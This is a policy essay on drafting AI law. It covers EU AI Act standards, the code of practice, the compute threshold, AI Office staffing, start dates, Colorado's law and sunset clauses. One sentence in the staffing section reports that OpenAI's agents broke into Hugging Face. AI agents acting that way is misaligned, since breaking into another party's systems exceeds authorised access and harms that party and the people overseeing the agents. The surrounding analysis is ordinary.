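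The Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models by October 2026. If it requested one in January 2027 and the first standard again took 41 months, that standard would arrive in June 2030. METR estimates that AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, so the experts would be describing tests for models that had changed greatly since the work began. That is a fair reason to wait before fixing the tests in a standard, but waiting leaves providers without the presumption of conformity that a standard creates. The Commission points them to the code of practice instead.

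### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Commission's AI Office started the drafting in September 2024. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part in four working groups. Independent experts, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts for comment. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, mainly simplified the structure and added missing details.

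The AI Act set a deadline of May 2, 2025 for the code, three months before the duties for general-purpose models began. The final version came out on July 10, about ten weeks late, which left providers 23 days before those duties began. It had taken less than ten months to write. The standards committees were slower partly because they had to cover more subjects and get national bodies to agree, but a few chairs with the authority to settle disputes can clearly work faster than a process that needs consensus.

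According to the European Commission, the code has three separately written chapters. All providers of general-purpose models can use the transparency and copyright chapters, while the safety and security chapter is for the few whose models pose systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the transparency chapter has companies fill in a standard form about each model, including its data, compute and energy use, and keep it for at least ten years. The safety chapter requires a company to write and follow a framework for identifying, testing and reducing systemic risks.

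More than two dozen companies had signed the code by the time the duties began in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Refusing to sign the code has limited legal consequences, because the duties come from the Act and apply to all providers, whether or not they sign. The European Commission's FAQ on the Act explains that a provider can show compliance through the code, which the Commission assessed as adequate on August 1, 2025, or by other adequate means. A company that has signed therefore knows what evidence the AI Office expects, while Meta has to design its own and persuade officials that it is good enough. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.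 But only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance, according to the European Parliament's researchers, so even a company that follows the whole code has a weaker legal defense than it would under a standard.

Signing the code may matter more than the legal text suggests, because much depends on how the AI Office treats each company. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reports that the Office relies mainly on technical discussions with providers and reserves its formal powers for when these fail. It also summarizes an analysis by Joel Christoph of the Harvard Kennedy School, who expects the different treatment of signatories to affect how seriously companies take the rules.

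The code also leaves some of the hardest questions to providers. The Act requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks. Under the code, they define levels of risk by what their models can do and decide in advance which levels are acceptable. Each company therefore sets much of the standard that officials will use to judge it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, criticizes this arrangement because providers make consequential decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as decisions. The paper proposes a public list of these choices. Each company would have to show what it chose but could still choose freely.

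That proposal suits abilities that nobody has characterized. If twelve companies have to explain when they stopped testing for biological risks, officials can compare the answers and may eventually have enough evidence to write a common rule. Until then, disclosure would not stop a company from choosing a lenient answer.

Even the simpler parts of the code have needed more explanation. Deciding who within a company is responsible for systemic risk involves no unknown capability, but in October 2026, fifteen months after the code, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a long legal analysis of a single commitment on the question. It covers four roles, including owning a risk and independently checking how others manage it, and adds a detailed checklist.

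### The 10^25 threshold since 2023

The code's safety chapter matters only if the Act puts the right models in the systemic-risk class. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) made this point while the chairs were still writing the code. Models enter the systemic-risk class mainly by exceeding the compute threshold. Under Article 51(3), reprinted in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". It can also add benchmarks and indicators.

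Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reads the provision on adjusting the threshold as a statutory duty. An earlier set of European Commission answers uses the words "may update", while a Commission FAQ uses "shall adjust this threshold when necessary". The difference has mattered little, because the Commission also judges when a change is necessary.

The article mentions two kinds of progress that could justify changing the threshold, sometimes in opposite directions. Better algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets more developers afford 10^25 operations, which is a reason to raise it if the class is meant to stay small.

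The class has grown since negotiators chose the threshold with GPT-4 and perhaps one other model in mind. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were at or above the threshold. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). A page on artificialintelligenceact.eu refers to estimates of hundreds within a few years.

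These totals are higher than the number of companies affected, since one developer can have several models. The European Commission's count may be lower than Epoch AI's. The Commission says it treats all versions a provider develops from the same large pretraining run as one model, even if the provider sells them under different names.

Governments began asking for a different threshold before the duties applied. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that in January 2025 France wanted a new threshold by August 2. The old figure was still in place when that date passed. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that Germany also wanted a higher figure, to ease the burden on local companies, and that the Commission planned to brief member states in September.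 Bengio also supported a revision, and industry lobbyists asked for 10^26.

The review looked closer in February 2026, when an internal Commission note listed it among the year's priorities (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). But in April Bertuzzi found that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. The same month, Ansari cited a recommendation to raise the figure to 10^26 and review it periodically, and noted that the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

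Parliament and the Council could have changed the 10^25 threshold when they amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026, but the consolidated text of July 27 shows that they left it unchanged. The Commission had preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital law. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarizes the November 18 meeting of the AI Board, where member states discuss how to apply the Act, and mentions no plan to change the threshold. It was still 10^25 in early December 2026, three years after the deal on the Act. If the Commission adopted a delegated act that month, the change would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest, because Parliament and the Council have three months to object.

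### Whether the Commission should have raised it

Most of the calls have been for a higher figure. If the purpose is to single out the leading models, a simple calculation supports them. Training compute at the frontier has doubled about every six months. A threshold that grew at the same rate from December 2023 would have doubled six times by December 2026, to

10^25 × 2^6 = 6.4 × 10^26.

At that rate the threshold would have passed 10^26, the figure many critics propose, in about August 2025, so a single tenfold increase now would already be too small by this measure. It would still shrink the class considerably for a while. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026, but more than 200 by 2030.

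If the purpose is to guard against dangerous abilities, the case for raising the threshold is much weaker. A model does not become safer because a competitor has trained a bigger one. Training methods have also improved, so a developer that uses 2 × 10^25 operations in 2026 can build a stronger model than GPT-4 was in 2023. Raising the threshold would free that developer from safety duties that negotiators thought necessary for GPT-4. Researchers now understand models of GPT-4's strength much better, and supporters of a higher threshold can point to this. But it helps their case only if models trained with just over 10^25 operations are no stronger than GPT-4, and many are stronger.

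The European Commission accepts that providers may rebut the Act's presumption by showing that their model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. The safety duties apply until the Commission agrees. This keeps the Act usable with an old threshold, but officials must review more requests as more models cross it. If 60 models were above the threshold and providers sought exemptions for 45 of them, officials would have to study 45 files to concentrate on the other 15 models.

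It might be better to use 10^25 as a simple first filter and attach the expensive duties to a higher threshold or to test results. The earlier European Commission answers mention adding further thresholds by delegated act. But the Commission probably could not divide the duties between these thresholds, because Article 51(3) gives it power over the thresholds, and the duties are in other articles. Parliament and the Council would probably have to make that change.

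### Delay, influence and control

Delegation was meant to save time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favor of compute limits, praises the EU's system because the Commission can update the threshold without a full vote in Parliament. In the three years since the deal, though, Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act itself while the Commission left the threshold unchanged. This is only one case, and the legislature had a deadline that the Commission lacked, but it shows that a faster procedure does not guarantee that rules will be updated sooner.

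Writing the tests into the Act would still have been worse for most technical detail. If Parliament and the Council had done so in 2023, the methods would now be out of date, and replacing them would require a new law. They would also have had to settle questions that specialists have still not resolved after three years of work. The delays are a stronger reason to improve the delegation than to do without it.

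The objection about industry influence is harder to answer. A large developer can afford to send several engineers to a standards committee for years, while a consumer group may struggle to send one. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* treats stakeholder representation as a separate problem from the complexity of the standards and access to them. Companies may also gain from delay. If the legislature postpones a duty when the standard is late, as it did for high-risk systems in 2026, the companies whose staff write the standard have less reason to hurry.

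Regulators need the companies' knowledge, since few outsiders have tested the strongest models. Independent chairs are a reasonable compromise because they can listen to developers without giving them a vote. Meta's complaint that the code went too far is some evidence that companies did not simply write it to suit themselves, though most of Meta's competitors signed it.

Parliament can block a delegated act but has no veto over the code of practice. If it thinks a harmonised standard falls short, it can object, but the Commission decides what to do. Access is also a problem, because standards bodies normally sell their documents. Someone who believes a hiring tool treated them unfairly should not have to buy the text that determines whether the company complied. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that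 the public interest required the Commission to release the ones at issue.

Setting technical detail in legislation can be less democratic than it seems. A few negotiators chose the 10^25 threshold in closed meetings, within days, and published no estimate of how many companies it would cover. The code's chairs released three drafts and collected comments on each. A legislature that debates a figure openly has more legitimacy than either process, but one that settles it overnight gives the public less chance to comment than a well-run delegated process does.

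### The AI Office's staff

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and restrict access to them. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit that does this work had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By late September, the *New York Times* put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40 people, as summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, which cannot impose fines, has more than 100 technical staff.

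A unit of 36 people has about one person for each of the 33 models that Epoch AI had counted by mid-2025. At 200 models, each person would have between five and six models. The staff also have to review safety frameworks, follow up incidents and advise on the threshold. Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament, criticized the level of enforcement after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, joined by members of Parliament and researchers, warn that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

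The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and the AI Office has invited bids for technical assistance, including tests of AI agents. Outside help is useful for individual projects, but the Office's own staff still have to decide what to test and whether a contractor's report is convincing. Thin staffing would weaken any AI law, but it does the most harm to one that delegates heavily, because the legislature has postponed the difficult decisions on the assumption that these officials will be able to make them.

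### Deadlines, fallbacks and a duty to act

"Shall adopt when necessary" is very hard to enforce, even though it sounds like an obligation. A government that sued the Commission over the compute threshold would have to prove that a change had become necessary. The Commission could answer that exemptions and individual designations already keep the class accurate.

A deadline in the law makes it much easier to prove that a regulator has failed to supply the technical detail. An EU law of 2012 required the Commission to define endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones, by December 13, 2013. Scientists disagreed about the criteria, and the Commission postponed its decision while it assessed the economic impact. Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law, because the deadline was clear and the law did not require an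 impact assessment first. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, almost four years late.

The case also shows the limits of a deadline, since the Court could establish the violation but could not write the definition. The law kept working because Parliament and the Council had written interim criteria into it, which regulators had to use until the Commission acted. These criteria were based on how chemicals were already classified for other dangers. They were crude, but companies and officials could apply them.

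The AI Act has fallbacks too, but they are weak. If standards bodies don't deliver an adequate standard on time, Article 41 allows but doesn't require the Commission to write "common specifications" that create the same presumption of compliance. The Commission must first ask for a standard, and it has not asked for one on general-purpose models, so it cannot yet use this route for them. Article 56 let the Commission write common rules if the code of practice was unfinished by August 2, 2025 or inadequate, but the code was finished and the Commission found it adequate.

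To avoid the same difficulty with a compute threshold, a drafter could require the Commission, by February 1 each year, either to adopt a new figure or to publish its reasons for keeping the old one. If it did neither, a formula in the law would set the threshold, for example at one tenth of the compute used in the third-largest training run developers had reported. If that run used 6 × 10^26 floating-point operations, the threshold would become 6 × 10^25. Using the third-largest run keeps one unusually large project from raising the threshold so far that everyone else is exempt. Models already in the class should stay there until officials remove them, because raising the threshold does not make a dangerous model safer.

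This formula suits a law aimed at the leading models. If the legislature is worried about a particular danger, the safer default is to leave the threshold unchanged until there is evidence for moving it. If a standard is late, a short official specification could apply until it is ready. Companies that find the specification too blunt would then have a reason to help finish the standard.

Drafters also need a way to fund the staff, and their choice of legal instrument can affect whether a court upholds it. The EU's Digital Services Act charges the largest online platforms a yearly fee for their own supervision, and an AI law could do the same with the largest developers. But in September 2025 the General Court annulled the fees charged to Meta and TikTok, holding that the Commission should have set out its method of calculation in a delegated act rather than in individual decisions.

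## Setting start dates, review dates and expiry dates

A drafter also has to decide when each duty starts, when officials must re-examine it and whether it expires automatically. A legislature that knows little about what AI systems will be able to do can use these dates to give itself time to learn and to correct its mistakes. Legislators have also used them to put off duties they had already voted for.

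### Conditional and fixed start dates in the EU

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education. They were due to start a year later for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and medical devices. By late 2025 the technical standards for these duties were behind schedule, and some member states had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce them.

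The Commission's November 2025 proposal tied the start dates to a Commission decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The Annex III duties would have started 6 months after that decision and the product duties 12 months after it. Even without a decision, the Annex III duties would have started by December 2, 2027 and the product duties by August 2, 2028.

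Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and made these two latest possible dates the fixed start dates. Their amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is dated July 8, 2026, less than four weeks before the Annex III duties would otherwise have applied.

The fixed dates can't be earlier than those under the Commission's plan, but they may be later. If the Commission had confirmed on December 1, 2026 that enough support was available, the Annex III duties would have started on June 1, 2027, six months before the fixed date. A decision after June 2, 2027 would not have brought them forward. Since only one harmonised standard had come out by October 2026, an early decision was unlikely if the Commission waited for the standards bodies. But the proposal also counted the Commission's own guidelines as support, so the Commission could have started the duties without waiting.

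The Commission argued that companies would spend more, and spend some of it on the wrong things, if they had to comply before anyone had explained how. Making the start date conditional on that explanation also avoids an unnecessary delay if it arrives early.

Parliament and the Council cared more about knowing the date. The two members who steered the file through the European Parliament wrote that they replaced the condition with fixed dates to ensure "legal certainty and predictability". National governments wanted "certainty and predictability for the market", according to the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). Two parliamentary committees backed fixed dates by 101 votes to 9, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, and the full Parliament later did the same,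 by 569 to 45.

Fixed dates were probably the better choice here. Under the conditional plan, a company that sells hiring software might have had only six months' notice. The Commission would also have decided whether its own guidelines and the standards it requested were "adequate", a term the proposal did not define. In return, the public would have gained at most a few months of earlier protection.

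A conditional start date is more useful when legislators can't predict to within several years when a reliable test will exist, as with tests for a model's ability to help build a biological weapon. The text then needs to specify who decides that the test is ready, what evidence they need, how much notice companies get and the latest date the duties can start. Without a latest date, companies whose staff help write the test could postpone their own duties by working slowly.

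A fixed date has a different weakness, which is that it does nothing to produce the missing standards. The European Parliament and Council say in a recital that the Commission "should ensure" that support is ready in time, but nobody can enforce a recital. If the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027. Companies know this, and those that waited in 2025 saved money compared with those that prepared for August 2026, so a second deadline is less credible than the first.

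Changing a date also reopens the law to other changes. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) warned that simplification could upset the "fragile equilibrium" of the original negotiations. The 2026 amendment contained much more than new dates, including the ban on AI-generated intimate images and different rules for machinery.

A drafter can soften a fixed start date by delaying fines. Duties for general-purpose models became binding in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their providers until August 2026. That gave providers a year in which mistakes carried little risk, and it gave officials a year to see which duties companies misunderstood.

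### Systems already on the market

A start date also determines which systems are exempt from the duties. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that is on the market before the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. One unit on the market is enough to exempt identical units sold later, according to a recital in the 2026 amendment. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool on December 1, 2027, it can keep selling identical copies for years without complying, while a competitor that releases its tool on December 3 has to comply from the start.

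Postponing the duties therefore also exempted some systems from them. A hiring tool released in March 2027 would have been covered under the original date, but its maker can now keep selling it without meeting the new requirements as long as the design stays the same.

This exemption is reasonable for a lift, which nobody should have to rebuild because of a new law, but it is harder to defend for software. It gives companies a reason to release products shortly before the deadline and then avoid improvements that might count as significant, including ones that would make the product safer. The Act limits the problem for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030 even if they have not changed. A drafter could set a similar final date for all systems.

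The negotiators set a fixed date for one smaller duty, which requires providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text to mark the output in a way that computers can detect. The Commission and the Council wanted to give systems already on the market until February 2, 2027, and Parliament wanted November 2, 2026. They settled on December 2, 2026. Nobody had based these dates on a measurement of how long the work takes, but every provider could plan for the agreed date.

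### The Colorado law that never started

Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive state AI laws, SB 205, in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers and users of these systems would have had to manage the risk of discrimination, assess the systems' impact and report problems to the attorney general. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026.

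In August 2025, after complaints from the technology industry, legislators postponed the start date to June 30, 2026 in a special session, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). A working group led by the governor's office then wrote a replacement. Its March 2026 draft dropped the requirements for risk-management programs and impact assessments, and the separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination.

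Meanwhile, Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged the law in court, and on April 27 a federal judge temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 189, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. As Morrison Foerster (2026) points out, the 2024 act will never take effect.

Colorado's new AI act starts on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The act mainly requires companies to inform people. For example, a company that uses automated technology to help decide on a job application must tell the applicant. If it rejects the applicant, it has 30 days to explain what part the technology played. The applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider, though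 only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires the attorney general to adopt rules on these explanations and reviews by January 1, 2027, the day the duties begin. If the rules come out at the last moment, companies will have no time to read them before they have to follow them. A drafter could avoid this by making the rules due six months earlier, or by starting the duties 90 days after the rules appear but no later than a fixed date.

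| Duties | Original start | Later start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---:|
| EU, high-risk uses in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| EU, high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |
| Colorado, SB 205 | February 1, 2026 | Replaced by a narrower act from January 1, 2027 | 11 months |
| California, SB 942 on detecting AI-generated media | January 1, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | 7 months |

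The long gap between passage and start was meant to give Colorado companies time to prepare, but it also gave opponents two more years to weaken the law before anyone had benefited from it. The opponents may still have been right. The original duties may have been unworkable, and the senator who sponsored the 2024 act, Robert Rodriguez, also sponsored its replacement. But no company ever had to follow the original duties, so nobody can know whether they would have worked.

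Utah did the reverse with its AI Policy Act, which took effect in May 2024, seven weeks after the governor signed it, and required little beyond telling consumers in certain cases that they were dealing with AI. Legislators narrowed it a year later in response to what Cooley calls "early implementation concerns". When a light duty starts quickly, legislators can learn from how it works in practice, whereas with a heavy duty that starts late they have mostly predictions from the people with the most at stake.

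### Review dates and who has to act on them

A review clause requires someone to re-examine a law by a set date but leaves the law in force. Article 112 of the AI Act contains several. Every year, the Commission has to review the banned practices in Article 5 and the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, and send its findings to Parliament and the Council. By August 2028 it has to report on transparency duties and supervision, among other subjects. By August 2029, and every four years after that, it has to evaluate the whole Act.

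The effect of a finding depends on who has the power to act on it. The Commission can usually add a use to Annex III itself by delegated act, but to ban another practice it can only propose an amendment, which Parliament and the Council must then pass. The yearly review doesn't cover the duties on providers of general-purpose models, which may not be reviewed until the 2029 evaluation, four years after they took effect.

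The yearly review played little part in the intimate-image ban, which was its first real test. Parliament and the Council added the ban to a bill about something else. In March 2026 Parliament's culture committee complained that the Commission had "failed to meet the deadline" for its previous assessment. The bill's final text mentions that Article 5 is under review but leaves out the complaint. A review clause without a penalty for lateness is easy to neglect, especially for an office as short-staffed as the one that supervises the AI Act.

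California's SB 53 requires a narrower review. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to consider whether a company could tell before training a model that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. These are sensible questions that a small department can answer in a year.

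But the department can only advise; the legislature has to pass a bill and the governor has to sign it. A California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Training compute for leading models doubles about every six months, so it would roughly quadruple between the recommendation and the new definition. The department would have to recommend a figure for the year after it writes.

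The legislature could also let a revised compute threshold take effect unless it votes to reject it. Congress took this approach to closing military bases, because members defended the bases in their own districts. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission drew up a list of closures, and once the president approved it, the list took effect unless Congress rejected all of it within 45 days. Doing the same for compute thresholds would be delegation, so it would have to stay within the limits on what legislatures may delegate.

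The AI Act's delegation of power shows how such a default can favor the Commission. The Commission's five-year power to change thresholds and lists will renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects by about May 1, 2029, three months before it ends. The next European elections are in June 2029, so members of Parliament would have to take up the question while campaigning. Most likely, neither body will object, however the Commission has used the power.

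### How a sunset clause changes the burden

A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it, so the people who want to keep the law have to assemble a majority, rather than the people who want to end it. Suppose 45 members of a 100-seat chamber want to keep an AI rule, 40 want to end it and 15 won't vote for either side. Neither side can reach 51 votes, so the rule stays in force if it is permanent and expires if it has a sunset clause.

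The legal scholar Jacob Gersen gave the best-known defense of temporary laws in his 2007 article *Temporary Legislation*. He argued that they let a legislature act first on poor information, then require it to decide again when it knows more. Gersen thought this was especially useful against newly recognized risks, where legislators may overreact to a frightening event, and he favored a presumption that laws on such risks should be temporary. AI capabilities that nobody has characterized fit well in this category of risk.

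The presumption in favor of sunset clauses is weaker if good laws often fail to be renewed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a needed rule brings a net benefit of 60 a year and a needless one a net loss of 40. Without a sunset clause, all needed rules and 70 percent of needless ones survive. With one, legislators renew 80 percent of needed rules and 20 percent of needless ones.

The clause then saves 0.5 × 40 = 20 if the rule is needless and costs 0.2 × 60 = 12 if it is needed. If q is the probability that the rule is needed, the clause is worth having when

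20 × (1 − q) > 12q,

which means when q is below 0.625. A legislature that is fairly sure of its rule should make it permanent, and one that is guessing should not.

Repeated expiry dates create a large risk of losing a needed rule, even when each renewal is likely. If the rule has a 90 percent chance of renewal each time, its chance of surviving five renewals is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. It makes more sense to give a rule one or two expiry dates, while legislators are still learning, and then make them choose between a permanent law and none.

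Sofia Ranchordás, in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws, which apply a rule to a limited group for a limited time so that officials can compare the results. Officials can learn more from an experiment than from a sunset clause, because they can see what happened to similar people without the rule. An experiment would suit hiring software, which thousands of employers use. Too few developers make the strongest AI models to allow a comparison, and a rule that covered only half of them would leave the danger from the others in place.

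### How often expiry leads to a real review

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in the United States in 1976. Under the law, state agencies would close on scheduled dates unless legislators renewed them. Within about five years, 36 states had such laws. Richard Kearney, a political scientist, surveyed the results in 1990 and found that about a third of those states had since repealed or suspended them. Reviews took a lot of legislators' time and led to the closure of few important agencies.

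Texas kept its sunset review system and has abolished dozens of agencies under it. A permanent commission of legislators runs the reviews with its own professional staff, and most agencies come up for review only once every twelve years. A sunset clause makes legislators vote, but they will have little evidence to go on if no one has had the time and money to investigate.

Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, which it passed six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two, Section 215, let the government demand business records. Congress renewed it several times without much change. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using it to collect the phone records of most Americans. When the power next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection.

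Most of the credit for that belongs to Snowden, and a court had also ruled against the program a few weeks earlier. But the expiry date mattered, because supporters of the program could not keep the power they had just by blocking a reform bill. The earlier renewals changed little because most members of Congress, and the public, didn't know how the government was using the law. This is another reason to add reporting duties to an early AI rule.

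Utah's AI Policy Act originally had a repeal date of May 1, 2025. Legislators moved it to July 2027 and narrowed the act's disclosure duties in the same session. They therefore revised the act rather than only extending it, though companies' complaints might have led to the same changes without a deadline.

New York's protections for state employees whose work automated systems might take over expire in July 2028. To keep them, the workers will have to win a new vote at a time when AI will probably be able to do more of their work than when the protections passed. Even when it looks like neutral caution, a sunset clause favors the people who would rather have no rule.

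The EU's temporary exemption for scanning messages shows how an end date can depend on an optimistic forecast. In December 2020, EU privacy rules began to cover online messaging services. Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU for images of child abuse, and reports of these images from the EU fell by more than half over the following months. Parliament and the Council then passed an exemption that let companies scan voluntarily until August 2024, by which time they expected to have a permanent law.

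The permanent law was not ready, because governments and members of Parliament could not agree on whether companies should ever have to search encrypted messages. They extended the temporary exemption to April 3, 2026. In December 2025 the Commission asked for two more years, and lawmakers were still negotiating the permanent law when the April date arrived. An expiry date can force a vote on a temporary rule without settling the disagreement that made it temporary.

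### Lobbying, compliance spending and accidental lapses

Critics say that temporary laws invite lobbying each time they are due to expire. The US tax credit for research is the standard example. Congress created it in 1981 as a temporary measure, extended it more than a dozen times and made it permanent only in 2015. Rebecca Kysar, a tax scholar, has argued that expiring tax provisions let legislators collect campaign contributions from the same companies repeatedly.

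An expiry date gives companies an occasion to lobby against a law, but a permanent law doesn't prevent such lobbying. Colorado's SB 205 had no general expiry date, and companies lobbied against its start date instead. Whether companies want the law renewed matters more. A tax credit tends to survive because the companies that want to keep it lobby for renewal, whereas companies that dislike a safety duty only have to prevent a renewal vote to let it expire. The public benefits from the duty but is harder to organize. Developers with strict safeguards may support renewal because it binds their less careful competitors, but a drafter shouldn't depend on that.

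Companies may also spend less on complying with a law that could soon disappear. Suppose a developer can build an automatic monitoring system for €3 million or pay people to do the same work for €1 million a year. If the law is permanent and the system lasts ten years, building it is clearly cheaper. If the law ends after two years, with a 25 percent chance of renewal for another two, the expected cost of paying people is

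€2 million + 0.25 × €2 million = €2.5 million,

so the company won't build the system. It still complies, but in a way that leaves nothing behind.

The objection that expiry dates discourage investment is weaker for safeguards that go out of date anyway. A filter built for one model may need replacing when the next model arrives a few months later, so its cost is recovered long before a three-year expiry date. The objection is stronger for secure buildings, trained staff and independent testing laboratories. An engineer will hesitate to join a testing company whose customers may no longer be required to hire it in two years.

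Laws can also lapse when hardly anyone wants them to. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected American companies from lawsuits for sharing information about cyberattacks. It had support in both parties but expired on September 30, 2025, as Congress failed to agree on a budget and the government shut down. Congress revived it temporarily about six weeks later. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act lapsed in March 2020, although the House had passed a renewal bill a few days earlier. The Senate passed an amended version in May, but the two chambers never agreed on one text.

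An accidental lapse would be more serious for a rule that keeps a dangerous model off the market. A developer could publish the model's parameters during a six-week gap, and no later law could recall the copies. Drafters can reduce this risk by setting the expiry date in the middle of a legislative term, away from elections and budget deadlines. They can also provide for one automatic six-month extension if the legislature has not voted. Opponents of the rule lose little if the extension can happen only once, though they may object that it weakens the expiry clause.

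### Which parts of an AI law should expire

Few laws need a single expiry date for the whole text. The provisions that depend most on guesses about AI should expire, while those that help officials check those guesses should stay in force.

| Part of the law | Expiry date? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compute figures and lists of dangerous abilities | Yes, after two or three years, with a fallback | They go out of date quickly |
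| Bans or pauses based on a suspected danger | Yes | They are costly if the suspicion is wrong |
| Required test methods | Yes, once a better method is available | Researchers are still improving them |
| Incident reports and disclosure | No | Legislators need them to judge the rest |
| The regulator and its power to investigate | No | It takes years to build up expertise |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | No | People won't speak up if the protection may end |

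A compute threshold that expires needs a fallback, because without a threshold the law might cover every developer or none. If legislators don't renew the threshold, a formula or the regulator's latest recommendation could replace it.

A ban on something already known to be harmful does not need an expiry date. The EU's prohibition on intimate-image generators is permanent, and three more years of evidence are unlikely to show that such images are harmless. The standard for adequate safeguards may go out of date, but it can change through guidance.

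The end of a pause can also be conditional. The Sanders-Casar bill would pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. This has the same flaw as a conditional start with no latest date. If a lawsuit or a hostile president keeps the department from ever finishing, a pause that legislators voted for as temporary becomes permanent. A final date would limit how long the department's delay could hold developers back, but it would also give them a reason to slow the department down. Supporters who fear an irreversible catastrophe may prefer to risk a permanent pause, and they should then defend the measure as an indefinite ban.

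The text should also state what happens to violations committed before the expiry date. US federal law has a general provision that preserves penalties after a temporary statute expires, but other legal systems may not. Without such a provision, a developer that broke the rule in the months before it expired could escape a fine by prolonging the case.

Finally, the review has to come early enough to inform the vote. For a ban that expires on January 1, 2030, the regulator's report might be due by January 1, 2029, which leaves a year for hearings and a new bill. Developers would have to supply their test results some months before the report is due. If the report came out in the last weeks of 2029, legislators would probably extend the ban unchanged and set another date, as they have often done with expiring laws.

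## What legal uncertainty costs and which drafting choices reduce it

Expiry dates, delegated standards and tests that officials can revise help a legislature correct its mistakes. They also make it harder for a company to predict whether a court or regulator will consider its conduct lawful. Companies often cite this legal uncertainty when they oppose AI rules. Economists have worked out how it changes the care a company takes, and a few have measured its costs, mostly outside AI.

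### How a vague duty leads to too much care or too little

A duty to take "reasonable" safety measures gives a company reasons to spend both less and more on safety. It may get away with doing too little, which is a reason to spend less. But each extra precaution also lowers its chance of paying any penalty, which can be a reason to spend more than the danger justifies. Calfee and Craswell (1985) showed in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* that either effect can be stronger. Later writers usually cite Craswell and Calfee's journal article on the same question, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

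Suppose the fine for a breach is 100, and a company has four options.

| Spending on safeguards | Chance that it counts as a breach | Expected total cost if regulators punish every breach | Expected total cost if they punish one in ten |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 50% | 60 | 15 |
| 30 | 10% | 40 | 31 |
| 40 | 2% | 42 | 40.2 |

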